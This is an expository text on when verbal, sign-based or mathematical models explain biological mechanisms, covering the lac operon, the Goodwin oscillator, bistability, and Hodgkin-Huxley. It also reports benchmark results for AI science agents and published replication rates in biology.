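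- The inducer is present if lactose is present and there is either full or basal expression.

Basal expression is always present in a cell with working lac genes. The same run now goes as follows.

| Step | Activator | Repressor | Inducer | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | On | Absent | Off |
| 1 | On | On | Present | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Present | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | Present | On |

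The steps show the order of events but not how long they take. The failed run showed that something was missing, but not what. The model would have worked just as well if lactose could enter the cell unaided and act as the inducer itself, so choosing the right correction requires evidence from outside the model.

The correction also stops the permease feedback from affecting the result. Since basal expression is always present, the new rule amounts to "the inducer is present if lactose is present". The feedback works by raising the amount of permease from a few molecules to thousands, and an on-off model can't distinguish between those amounts.

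To predict what a mutant will do, one changes the rule that the mutation affects. In a repressor knockout, where the repressor gene no longer works, the repressor is always off. In an operator mutant, where the repressor can't bind the operator, expression depends only on the activator. The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding a working repressor gene to these mutants on a separate piece of DNA.

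| Strain | Neither sugar | Lactose only | Glucose only | Both sugars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Repressor knockout | On | On | Off | Off |
| Operator mutant | On | On | Off | Off |
| Repressor knockout with added repressor gene | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Operator mutant with added repressor gene | On | On | Off | Off |

Under the model, the two mutants will behave identically on any combination of sugars, so growing them on different sugars can't show which is which. Adding the repressor gene will distinguish them if neither lactose nor glucose is present. This is the experiment from the Scientist AI example, and here its predicted results follow from the rules.

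"Off" in the table only means that expression isn't high. In a repressor knockout with glucose, nothing blocks the polymerase, so the standard account predicts a low level of transcription, though more than in a repressed wild-type cell. Finding some enzyme in this knockout would count against the two-level model but not against the mechanism.

The choice of variables also limits which mutations the model can handle. Because "expression" covers both the permease and the enzyme, the model can't represent a mutant that lacks only one of them. If the two proteins have separate rules and the inducer requires both, the model predicts that a mutant without beta-galactosidase will not switch on in lactose, since it can't make allolactose. Anyone asking a scientist AI for a model of this kind should therefore list the mutations or drugs of interest beforehand.

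### Following the signs along a path

Many questions are only about whether raising one thing raises or lowers another. For these, a plus or minus sign on each arrow may be enough. A plus means that raising the first thing raises the second, and a minus means that raising the first lowers the second. The signs along a path multiply, so the path's overall effect is negative if it has an odd number of minus signs and positive otherwise.

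Lactose increases the inducer (+), the inducer decreases repressor binding (−), and repressor binding decreases expression (−). The product of these signs is positive, so lactose should raise expression. Glucose acts through two paths. In the first, glucose decreases the activator's activity (−), and the activator increases expression (+). In the second, glucose blocks the permease (−), the permease increases the inducer (+), the inducer decreases repressor binding (−), and repressor binding decreases expression (−). Both products are negative, so glucose should lower expression whichever path is stronger.

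Some statements, such as "GRB10 binds IRS2", have no sign: they don't indicate whether the binding helps or hinders IRS2, and laboratories have reported both. Bachman and colleagues consulted the Cancer Dependency Map, which records how inactivating each gene affects the growth of more than 700 cancer cell lines. The effects of inactivating these two genes had a correlation of −0.137, which they took to favour inhibition. This is weak evidence about what the binding does, because the correlation is small and concerns cell growth, not IRS2 itself.

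Errors also add up along a path. If each link is 73% likely to be correct, independently of the others, a path of four links is entirely correct only about 28% of the time. Getting the sign of one link wrong reverses the prediction.

A path can also fail when every link is correct. Protein A may activate B in liver cells while B activates C only in neurons. Or A may add a phosphate to B at a site that doesn't influence B's effect on C. For this reason, Bachman and colleagues didn't count paths of several steps as explanations when they used INDRA to explain why inactivating two different genes had similar effects on cancer cells.

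In *Literature-driven extraction and computational prediction of causal statements linking genetic variants*, Jiang, Radivojac and Gyori (2026) reduced this problem by assembling 25,862 paths from mutations to biological processes or diseases, with all the links within each path taken from a single publication. Using a single publication makes it more likely that the links belong together, but a path can still leave out important qualifications. One path runs from a mutation in the protein alpha-synuclein to the enzyme caspase 1 and then to Parkinson's disease, but the source sentence for the last link only suggests that caspase 1 causes the disease's pathology in neurons "under certain toxic stimuli".

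The main weakness of sign reasoning is that signs alone can't determine the direction of an effect when two paths lead to the same place with opposite signs. Such conflicts become more likely as the number of paths grows. If the signs of five paths were independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, all five would agree only one time in 16. A program could report the majority sign, but one strong path can outweigh several weak ones. A scientist AI should instead report that the direction is undetermined and show the conflicting paths.

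The lac operon contains such a conflict. Beta-galactosidase makes the inducer, allolactose, from lactose, so more enzyme should mean more inducer. But the enzyme also splits lactose and breaks down allolactose, and both reactions should reduce the inducer. A cell with no enzyme makes no allolactose, so adding the first few enzyme molecules must raise the inducer level. Adding more to a cell that already has thousands might lower it, depending on how fast lactose enters and how fast the enzyme carries out each reaction. A single plus or minus on the arrow from enzyme to inducer can't represent an effect that changes direction.

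## Deciding when a mechanism needs equations

A little algebra shows when extra beta-galactosidase raises the inducer level and when it lowers it. Suppose lactose enters the cell at a steady rate and growth dilutes the cell's contents at rate *d*. The amount of enzyme is *E*. The enzyme removes lactose and allolactose with the same rate constant *k*, and turns a fixed share of the lactose into allolactose. The steady level of allolactose is then proportional to

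*E* / (*d* + *kE*)².

This rises with *E* until *kE* = *d*, then falls. With *d* and *k* both equal to 1, increasing *E* from 0.1 to 1 triples the inducer, and a further increase to 10 returns it to its starting level. Both signs on the arrow are therefore right, positive at low enzyme levels and negative at high ones.

Equations put some readers off and often require rates that nobody has measured, so it helps to know which questions can't be answered without them.

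### One ring, two behaviours

In 1965 the biologist Brian Goodwin modelled a gene that represses itself through a ring of three steps. The gene's RNA, *x*, leads to a protein, *y*, which makes a repressor, *z*, that blocks transcription of the gene. This ring can oscillate, with repressor building up until transcription falls, then decaying until transcription resumes. It can also settle at a steady level, with just enough repressor to hold transcription constant. Someone tracing the ring in words would probably expect the oscillation.

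Goodwin's equations, with equal decay rates *γ* for simplicity, are

d*x*/d*t* = *a* / (1 + (*z*/*K*)ⁿ) − *γx*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *γy*

d*z*/d*t* = *cy* − *γz*.

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are production rates, and *K* is the level of repressor that halves transcription. The exponent *n* is the Hill coefficient, which measures how steeply repression rises with the level of repressor. With *n* = 1, going from 10% to 90% repression takes 81 times as much repressor. With *n* = 2 it takes nine times as much, and with *n* = 8 only 1.7 times.

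The ring oscillates when a small wave can keep going round it, which requires the wave to return in step with itself and no smaller than before. Repression turns a peak in *z* into a trough in transcription, which shifts the wave by half a cycle, or 180°. The three steps must together delay it by another 180°, so each must delay it by 60°. A step that delays a wave by an angle *φ* also multiplies its size, relative to the average level, by cos *φ*. Since cos 60° is 1/2, the three steps together shrink the wave to an eighth of its size.

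Repression therefore has to magnify the wave eightfold, so that a 1% rise in *z* cuts transcription by 8%. In the Hill formula, a 1% rise in *z* cuts transcription by *nR*%, where *R* is the share of transcription that the repressor is already blocking. *R* is always less than 1, so the ring can keep oscillating only if *n* is greater than 8.

Exceeding 8 isn't enough by itself. With *n* = 10, the repressor must also block more than 80% of transcription at the steady level. Nguyen and Kulasiri (2009), in *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour*, showed that the threshold is lowest when the three decay rates are equal. For unequal rates it is

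(*γ*₁ + *γ*₂)(*γ*₂ + *γ*₃)(*γ*₃ + *γ*₁) / (*γ*₁*γ*₂*γ*₃),

which comes to 24.2 if one substance decays ten times as fast as the other two. Adding a fourth step with the same decay rate lowers the threshold to 4, because each step then has to delay the wave by only 45°. They also found that a three-step chain never oscillates if the repressor blocks the second or third step instead of the first. A biologist can apply that last result to a diagram without any numbers, but somebody had to do the mathematics first.

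Intuition and a few trial runs are both poor guides here. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Goodwin concluded from simulations on an analog computer that a Hill coefficient of 2 or 3 was enough to sustain oscillations. J. S. Griffith proved in 1968 that the threshold is much higher. Below it, the ring still oscillates for a while, but the swings shrink, and an experiment lasting only a couple of cycles could easily miss the difference.

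On-off rules can also give the wrong answer. Suppose *x* is on when *z* is off, *y* copies *x*, and *z* copies *y*. If all three start in the off state and update together, they repeat a six-step cycle forever. An on-off rule acts like an infinitely large Hill coefficient, so this logical model predicts a rhythm even for rings that would settle to a steady state.

The threshold matters because real repression is seldom so abrupt. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé (2013), in *The Goodwin Model*, report that cooperative binding rarely gives a Hill coefficient above 3 or 4. A biologist who finds a three-step ring in a cell with a rhythm should suspect that something is missing from the diagram. One candidate is a protein whose activity changes only after several of its sites have gained phosphate. In their simulations this gave a steep enough response, provided the phosphate reactions were faster than the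 rest of the ring. They also had to assume that the last phosphate comes off unusually quickly, and found no experimental evidence for this. Another candidate is decay that saturates when a substance is abundant, which *Are circadian amplitudes and periods correlated?* lists among the changes that lower the Hill coefficient needed.

### A switch that depends on the cell's past

The lac operon's permease feedback is positive, so it typically behaves like a switch. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner studied it with TMG, an artificial inducer that the permease imports but the cell can't break down. At intermediate doses, cells that already had plenty of permease kept making it, while cells without it stayed off. Genetically identical cells in the same medium could therefore remain in different states for generations.

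In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the range of doses over which this happens. They made the lac promoter also drive a gene for green fluorescent protein. They started with cells that were either fully on or fully off, then grew them for 20 hours in different amounts of TMG. Without glucose, cells ended up off below 3 micromolar and on above 30, whatever their history. Between those doses, most cells stayed as they had started. Cells that were on glowed over a hundred times as brightly as the others, with none in between. Averaging over the population would have shown a smooth rise instead.

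A diagram with a feedback loop shows that a switch is possible, but not whether there is one. A small model makes the conditions clear. Let *u* be the inducer inside the cell, in units of the amount that inactivates half the repressor. Let *ρ* be the repression factor, the ratio of full expression to basal expression. If inducer molecules act on the repressor in pairs, expression as a fraction of its maximum is (1 + *u*²)/(*ρ* + *u*²). The amount of inducer in the cell depends in turn on how much permease there is, so at a steady level

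*u* = *A*(1 + *u*²)/(*ρ* + *u*²),

where *A* increases with the TMG outside. Multiplying out gives

*u*³ − *Au*² + *ρu* − *A* = 0.

When the cubic has three positive solutions, the lowest and highest are the stable "off" and "on" states, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. It can have three only if *ρ* is greater than 9. If inducer molecules acted singly, *u* would replace *u*² in the formula for expression, and there would be only one positive solution at any dose. The usual diagram of the operon would look the same in every case.

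Ozbudak and colleagues measured a repression factor of about 170. Their model also put the minimum for a switch at 9, and they tested this by adding binding sites that drew repressor away from the operon. Cells with a repression factor of 50 still behaved as a switch, but those with a factor of 5 responded gradually. This is good evidence for the model, because it predicted a change in the kind of response before anyone had made the cells.

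With *ρ* = 170, the cubic has three solutions when *A* is between about 26 and 86. Uptake rises roughly as the 0.6 power of the TMG concentration outside the cell, so this interval corresponds to about a sevenfold range of doses. The measured range was tenfold, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

The range also changes with conditions. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* (Gordon, Halliday and colleagues, 2009) used 6 micromolar TMG, a dose at which the state of wild-type cells depends on their history. Raising transcription of the repressor gene about tenfold abolished that dependence at the same dose. *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* (Julou, Gervais and colleagues, 2025) found that the dose needed to switch cells on also depends strongly on growth rate. Growth dilutes both the permease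 and the inducer, so doubling the growth rate should roughly quadruple that dose. When the food was varied, the dose did rise roughly with the square of growth rate, by almost a hundredfold between the slowest and fastest growth.

At 20 micromolar, none of the cells growing on glycerol switched on, while most cells that had stopped growing switched on within several hours. But when Julou and colleagues slowed growth by blocking protein synthesis instead of changing the food, the critical dose stayed the same. The effect of slower growth on switching therefore depends on what slowed it, as does its effect on ribosome content.

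All of this concerns an artificial inducer. Lactose behaves differently, probably because the enzyme that converts it into the inducer also breaks the inducer down. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli* (2007) reports that recent single-cell studies had found two stable states with TMG but not with lactose. *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* reports that, when cells were given lactose, those with at least one molecule of the enzyme and some permease responded readily. The others had to wait for a chance burst of expression, sometimes for several generations, but all eventually switched on. If a scientist AI answered that "the lac operon is bistable because of its permease feedback", it would be right about TMG but probably wrong about lactose, the sugar the operon evolved to use.

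### Are the equations part of the explanation?

Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that in cases like these the equations belong in the mechanistic explanation. They call an account a *dynamic mechanistic explanation* if it first breaks a system into parts and operations, then uses a mathematical model to work out how these behave together over time. The model's variables and terms have to correspond to the parts and operations, as in Kaplan and Craver's standard.

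Their main example is the circadian clock of the fruit fly. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer traced mutants with short, long or missing daily rhythms to a single gene, *per*. In 1990 Hardin, Hall and Rosbash found that the gene's RNA and its protein, PER, rise and fall every day, with the protein about eight hours behind. They proposed that PER enters the nucleus and inhibits its own gene. A person can run through this loop in their head and get a plausible daily cycle but, as the Goodwin ring shows, can't tell whether the cycle would continue or die out.

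In 1995 Albert Goldbeter wrote five equations for the loop, covering steps such as PER's transport into the nucleus. Depending on the parameter values, the system either settled to a steady state or oscillated with a period of about 24 hours. Varying the maximum rate of PER breakdown gave periods between 19.3 and 64 hours, which suggested how a mutation might shorten or lengthen a fly's daily rhythm.

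Goldbeter's equations established that a loop in which PER represses its own gene could keep time. This made the proposed mechanism a better how-possibly account, but didn't show that it was correct. Finding out how the repression happens took laboratory work. PER turned out to lack the region it would need to bind DNA, so it couldn't repress its gene directly. In mammals, PER works with another protein, CRY, to remove an activator from the DNA.

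Equations were useful again when biologists turned from single cells to the brain. Rat clock neurons grown separately had periods ranging from about 21 to 26 hours, although the intact animal keeps a regular rhythm. In 2005 Gonze and colleagues simulated 1,000 Goodwin-type oscillators with a shared chemical signal. When the oscillators did not respond to the signal, their periods varied widely, but when they responded strongly enough, they synchronised. A drawing of neurons joined by arrows would be the same in both cases.

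Ingo Brigandt argued in 2013 that mathematics can be indispensable even for answering qualitative questions. For example, the answer to why the rhythm persists depends on how steep the repression is. Tudor Baetu added in 2015 that a quantitative model can expose gaps in a mechanism that had seemed complete. The Goodwin threshold exposed such a gap, since it implies that a simple ring with ordinary binding can't keep time.

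Other philosophers have seen equations and mechanisms as competing kinds of explanation. Zednik (2011) describes how, in debates about cognitive science, many treated explanations by dynamical equations as covering-law explanations rather than mechanistic ones. Goldbeter's model doesn't fit this division, because it derives a rhythm from equations about named parts. The best-known model in neuroscience is a harder case.

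#### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal that travels along a nerve fibre. If *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* its capacity to store charge and *I* the applied current, then at one point on the membrane

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*q*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃).

The last three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a small leak. Each current is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, multiplied by the difference between the voltage and the level at which that current would stop. The quantities *m*, *h* and *q* vary between 0 and 1, at rates that depend on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponents and the rates to fit measurements on squid nerve with the voltage held fixed. They then used the equations to predict that a signal would travel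 at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

Carl Craver has argued that Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential was a superb description but not yet an explanation. Nobody knew what three of its variables stood for in the membrane, and Hodgkin and Huxley themselves warned that a good fit was not evidence for any particular picture of the membrane. On Craver's view, the explanation came when biologists discovered ion channels and how they open. Marcel Weber replied that the physical laws relating voltage to the flow of ions were already explanatory. Arnon Levy argued in 2014 that the model explains the behaviour of the whole membrane by adding up many small independent events, and that it can do so without specifying what each event consists of.

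Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks what each term is supposed to explain. The equation explains why the voltage shoots up and then falls, because it describes sodium flowing in and potassium then flowing out. Changing the sodium outside the fibre also changes the height of the signal, much as the equation implies. Craver is right that the equation doesn't explain why a rise in voltage lets more sodium through, since *m*³*h* only summarises the measurements there. A scientist AI that returns a formula should therefore mark which terms stand for known parts or activities and which it fitted to data.

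#### Explanations that may be mathematical and not causal

Ross surveys a more radical view, that some biological explanations get an important part of their force from mathematics and not from causes. Ross discusses three classes of these explanations: those that appeal to the shape of a network or some other constraint, those that appeal to what is optimal or efficient, and minimal models such as Fisher's account of the sex ratio.

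The square-cube law is an example of a constraint. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its leg bones only fourfold, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. No intervention could change these ratios. The periodical cicada, which emerges every 13 or 17 years, is an example of optimality. A 12-year cicada would meet a predator with a four-year cycle every time it emerged, whereas a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 52 years, because 13 is prime.

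In both examples the mathematics has to be combined with a causal claim. One claim is that bones break under too much load, and the other is that predation favoured cicadas that avoided predators with regular cycles. There is little direct evidence that it ever did, and the fact that 13 is prime can't provide any. The explanation based on the Goodwin threshold likewise combines the mathematical fact that (cos 60°)³ = 1/8 with the causal claim that a cell contains a ring of three such steps. Whatever we call these explanations, experiments can refute only their causal premises, so a user should ask a scientist AI to list those premises.

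### How much a description in words can predict

Verbal explanations fail badly for the Goodwin ring and the lac switch, but these cases don't show how often that happens. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, although its purpose was to test AI systems. Its benchmark, MechHypoBench, has 300 tasks from 14 scientific fields and scores the same mechanisms both with and without equations.

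To build each task, the researchers turned a mechanism from a published paper into a graph of processes with numerical functions and parameters. They used the variables in a real dataset from an unrelated source as the experimental conditions and calculated what the mechanism would produce under each one, adding some noise. The 300 tasks draw on 244 papers and 150 datasets. The researchers replaced the original scientific terms with neutral labels so that an AI agent couldn't solve a task by recalling the paper.

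The agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis in any form. The test is a set of hidden comparisons, each between two conditions that differ in exactly one respect, such as the dose or an earlier exposure. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and the comparisons, and gives the probabilities that the response increases, decreases or stays the same in each comparison. This prevents the agent from using anything it noticed in the data but left out of its hypothesis.

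The researchers sorted the tasks using a simple baseline that considers each factor separately. In ten comparisons, it makes one to three mistakes on each of the 120 easy tasks and six to ten on each of the 180 hard ones. In the hard tasks, therefore, the effect of one factor depends heavily on the others.

For comparison, the interpreter read two descriptions of the true mechanism. One described its dependencies, interactions and conditions in words, and the other added the equations and parameters. In the controls, the interpreter received either no hypothesis or one from a different task. In the table, agreement is the percentage of directions that matched the true mechanism. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the interpreter gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Giving all three answers the same probability gives a log loss of 1.10. Each cell shows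 the result for easy tasks, then for hard ones. "Skills" are files of scientific guidance that some runs could consult.

| Hypothesis | Agreement, no skills | Agreement, with skills | Log loss, no skills | Log loss, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8 / 97.5 | – | 0.165 / 0.133 | – |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6 / 82.9 | – | 0.458 / 0.538 | – |
| Hypothesis from another task | 38.1 / 39.9 | – | 2.916 / 3.146 | – |
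| No hypothesis | 16.7 / 16.8 | – | 1.935 / 2.002 | – |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 / 49.3 | 64.9 / 50.8 | 0.925 / 1.385 | 0.926 / 1.323 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4 / 31.2 | 40.1 / 30.0 | 1.725 / 2.157 | 1.795 / 2.319 |
| Codex, GLM-5.2 | 40.9 / 28.7 | 42.5 / 28.1 | 1.657 / 2.046 | 1.622 / 2.046 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 / 28.8 | 42.1 / 28.8 | 1.499 / 1.882 | 1.588 / 1.964 |
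| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2 / 34.0 | 45.3 / 31.8 | 1.641 / 2.027 | 1.723 / 2.190 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.2 | 45.7 / 28.7 | 42.2 / 29.0 | 1.510 / 2.067 | 1.672 / 2.057 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 / 43.8 | – | 1.031 / 1.448 | – |
| AutoDiscovery, GPT-5.6 Sol (40 tasks) | 27.5 / 27.1 | – | 1.474 / 1.526 | – |

Removing the equations from the true mechanism lowered scores by 9.2 percentage points on easy tasks and 14.6 on hard ones. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with skills, scored a further 22.7 and 32.1 points below the description in words, so replacing the true mechanism with the agent's lowered scores more than twice as much as leaving out the equations. A correct mechanism in words is generally preferable to a doubtful one with precise parameters.

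This comparison favors the description in words in some ways. The hidden comparisons test only directions, and a description that gets every direction right can still be useless for setting a dose. The description also came from the same graph as the equations, so whoever wrote it knew which conditions mattered. A biologist working from experiments would probably leave some of them out. Even so, errors on hard tasks fell from 17.1% to 2.5% when the interpreter had the equations, so the equations mattered for directions too.

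A language model interpreted the hypotheses and may have misread some, though its high scores with the equations suggest that it seldom misread clear ones. The responses were simulated, so the test measures whether an agent can recover a mechanism that people specified, not whether it can discover one in nature. The general agents also produced valid outputs for only 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, depending on the configuration, and Xie and colleagues scored the missing ones as if there were no hypothesis. An agent with 214 valid outputs and 40% agreement on those would score about 33% overall. Missing outputs may therefore partly explain why, on hard tasks, every system without GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than a hypothesis from another task.

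Smaller experiments suggest that the agents missed patterns in data they already had. On 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents summaries of how the response varied across conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but they raised agreement by 10 points for both agents. Asking the agents to keep structured records of their own findings raised agreement by only about 2 points. Systems built for scientific discovery didn't do better. AI-Scientist-v2 and AutoDiscovery both used GPT-5.6 Sol and scored below the same model in Codex. On AutoDiscovery's 40 tasks, Codex without skills reached 47.1% on easy tasks and 35.8% on hard ones.

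### When to ask for equations

A description in words is usually a sensible place to start, because it's easier to check and doesn't need measured rates. Whether to add equations depends on the mechanism and the question.

| Feature | What words leave open | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether the system settles, oscillates or has two stable states | The conditions for each behaviour |
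| Opposing paths | Which path is stronger | The net effect, and where its direction changes |
| A threshold | How close the system is to it | The threshold, and the current value in the same units |
| Timing | Whether a delay is minutes or days | Production and decay rates |
| Dose | How much of a change produces how much effect | A dose-response curve, with the range over which anyone has tested it |

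Feedback doesn't always require equations. If a biologist only wants to know what happens when the lac repressor gene is broken, the permease loop hardly matters, because the operon no longer needs inducer. The loop matters for predicting whether the operon will be on or off in a cell given an intermediate dose of inducer. For some questions about timing, one measured rate may be enough, because once a cell stops making a protein that decays at rate *γ*, the amount falls by half in 0.69/*γ*.

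Missing measurements are a common reason for not writing equations, but a rough range is often enough. A scientist AI can run the model across all plausible values and report which behaviours occur. If the operon switches on at every plausible uptake rate, the exact rate doesn't matter. If the result changes within the range, the AI should report the value at which it changes, so that a biologist knows what to measure and how precisely.

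Sometimes an explanation can be tested without knowing any rates. Suppose a scientist AI explains a daily rhythm with a three-step Goodwin ring, in which each substance decays in proportion to its amount and the repressor has a Hill coefficient of 4. That ring can't keep oscillating, whatever its production and decay rates, so the explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

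## Checking an explanation before any experiment

The Goodwin ring with a Hill coefficient of 4 can be ruled out on paper. Few explanations fail so clearly, but a careful reader can find many other mistakes before anyone runs an experiment.

Bruno Lemaitre's laboratory in Lausanne has gone back through 400 papers on the fruit fly's immune system, claim by claim. When bacteria or fungi infect a fly, two signalling pathways called Toll and Imd switch on genes for peptides that kill microbes. Researchers have sometimes put a molecule in the wrong pathway or given it a role it doesn't have. A scientist AI that learns from their papers could repeat these mistakes.

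### Five checks, in order

| Question | What to look at | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is each part identified unambiguously? | The database entry for each gene or molecule, and the strain or reagent in the experiment | Stop, because the other checks depend on this one |
| Does each link have a source that supports it? | The sentence or figure itself, its species and cell type, and any later correction | Mark the link as a guess |
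| Is it clear whether each effect is direct? | Whether the experiment could rule out steps in between | Treat the effect as indirect |
| Do the signs along each path match the observed effect? | The product of the signs | Look for a wrong or missing link |
| Does the account imply anything it was not built from? | Published data that played no part in writing it | Don't count its fit to the evidence as a test |

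Researchers can misidentify the part that causes an effect. In early experiments, a commercial preparation of LPS, a molecule from the outer coat of some bacteria, switched on the Imd pathway. Experiments with purer samples later showed that the trigger was peptidoglycan, a bacterial cell wall component that commonly contaminates such preparations. Mutant animals can lead to the same mistake. The flies that many laboratories used to study the gene *eiger* also had a mutation in the immune gene *NimC1*, which may have caused some of the effects that researchers had credited to *eiger*.

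A link in an explanation can have a citation that doesn't support it. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 explain what groups of genes do, then add citations to its sentences. Of 489 citations, 22% did not clearly support the sentence they were attached to. The reviewers read only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may have contained the evidence in their full text.

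The source also has to be about the right cells at the right time. One paper reported that scavenging cells in the fly embryo need a protein called Undertaker to engulf dead cells. But expression data show that its gene is active only in the adult eye, which is enough to raise doubt about the claim without an experiment. Lemaitre's group found that the blood cells of larvae without the gene engulfed dead cells normally.

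Sources can also be corrected after publication. In *Correction*, Cammarata-Mouchtouris, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) withdrew a statement about how soon after infection certain fly immune genes switch on, because the corresponding author couldn't reproduce the result. The journal considered the original paper's overall conclusions unaffected. An explanation that used the withdrawn statement as a link would need to drop it, but could keep links that rest on the paper's other results.

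The fly receptor 18-wheeler shows why it matters whether an effect is direct. A 1997 paper concluded that the receptor senses bacteria and helps switch on antibacterial genes. In 2002 other researchers found that losing it slows the fly's development, including that of the fat body, the organ that makes most of the antibacterial peptides. An arrow from 18-wheeler to the peptides is correct if it means only that flies without the receptor make less of them. But a reader who took the effect as direct would probably be wrong to expect that a drug blocking the receptor in adult flies would weaken their defences.

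The sign check is quick and can be informative. Suppose a path has four links, and each sign has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All four are right about 66% of the time. If the product of the signs matches an overall effect that is beyond doubt, that probability rises to about 93%, because only an even number of errors could still produce a match. The check doesn't work if whoever wrote the account already knew the overall effect and chose the signs to fit it.

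The last check is to derive a consequence of the account that nobody used in building it. Researchers first assigned a protein called PGRP-SD to the Toll pathway. If that were right, the protein should recognise the type of peptidoglycan that triggers Toll. Later studies showed that it binds the type that triggers the Imd pathway, and that Imd controls its gene. Both findings had been in print for several years before a 2016 study with new mutants placed PGRP-SD in the Imd pathway. A scientist AI that compared the original claim with those findings could have questioned that claim without an experiment.

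### How doubt accumulates along a chain

An explanation can pass all five checks and still probably be wrong somewhere. If it has ten independent links, each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 links, it is about 12%.

The probability of the whole chain doesn't show which links are doubtful. Nine links at 99% and one at 40% give about 37%, while ten links at 90% give about 35%. An experiment that confirmed the 40% link would raise the first chain to 91%, but confirming one link of the second would raise it only to 39%. A scientist AI should therefore report a probability for each link as well as for the whole chain.

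Links are seldom fully independent. Several may come from the same laboratory, the same strain of mouse or the same database, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This makes the chain more likely to be right than multiplying their probabilities would indicate. In the extreme case, where ten links at 90% are either all right or all wrong, the chain has a 90% chance of being right.

Dependence can also lower the chance that the whole chain holds, as when two well-supported links hold only in different kinds of cell. If ten links each fail 10% of the time and never two at once, one of them is always wrong, so the chain always fails. The chance that ten links at 90% all hold can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90%, so it is worth asking what the links have in common before trusting the figure of 35%.

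Shared sources have a different effect on a single link, where they make the evidence weaker than the number of papers suggests. Ten papers that all used the same contaminated preparation provide little more evidence than one. It makes sense to discount for this overlap when estimating each link, before considering how the links depend on one another. A further discount is necessary if the system tried hundreds of chains and reported the one that fitted best, since some wrong chains will fit by luck.

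A successful prediction can restore some of the lost confidence. Suppose the ten-link chain implies a result that nobody used to build it, and that this result would have a 20% chance of occurring if the chain were wrong. Finding the result in published data raises the chain's probability from 35% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2), or about 73%, which is a bigger gain than confirming any one of the ten links would give.

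### How often published claims hold up

The 90% in these examples is an assumption. Three large projects give some idea of what percentage to assume for a claim from a biology paper.

The Reproducibility Project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Reviewers approved each protocol before the work began. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team managed to repeat only 50 experiments from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments.

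The 50 experiments covered 158 effects. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that 79% of the positive effects were in the same direction as the original, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. Of the 112 effects that could be judged by five yes-or-no criteria, 46% met at least three. Larger original effects were more likely to replicate.

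The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, chose experiments by method rather than by fame, from papers published between 1998 and 2017 by mostly Brazilian teams. Each experiment used one of three common techniques: a test of cell survival, a measurement of RNA, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The initiative planned for three laboratories to repeat each experiment without knowing the original result. According to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the organisers, the laboratories filled gaps in the published methods themselves, because the organisers wanted to know how often the published information was enough.

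A committee that hadn't seen the results accepted 90 replications of 45 experiments as valid. Success rates ranged from 20% to 44%, depending on the criterion. The median difference between the experimental and control groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

| Outcome | Cancer biology | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effect in the original direction | 43% | 20% |
| New estimate within the original 95% confidence interval | 43% | 29% |
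| Smaller effect than the original | 97% | 91% |
| Significant effect in the opposite direction | 7% | 4% |

The cancer column covers the 97 positive effects with numerical results. Some failed replications in both projects may have missed real effects. In Brazil, measurements varied more than the organisers had expected, which made real effects harder to detect. But even among the 35 experiments with enough statistical power, only 26% showed a significant effect in the original direction.

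The last two rows of the table matter most for checking a mechanism. The effect behind a published arrow is seldom clearly in the opposite direction, but it is often much weaker than reported, or absent. Reasoning from signs can still work if an effect is weaker than reported, but not if it is absent. A model with rates taken from the original papers could be badly wrong in either case.

In the fly project, Lemaitre's group extracted 1,006 major claims from papers published between 1959 and 2011, then looked for later work that supported or contradicted each one. They accepted evidence from other methods, so a claim could pass even if nobody had repeated the original experiment. They and other laboratories also ran new experiments on 45 major claims that nobody had followed up. After this, 61% of the claims counted as verified, 7% counted as contradicted, and 24% remained untested. Most of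 the rest were partly right.

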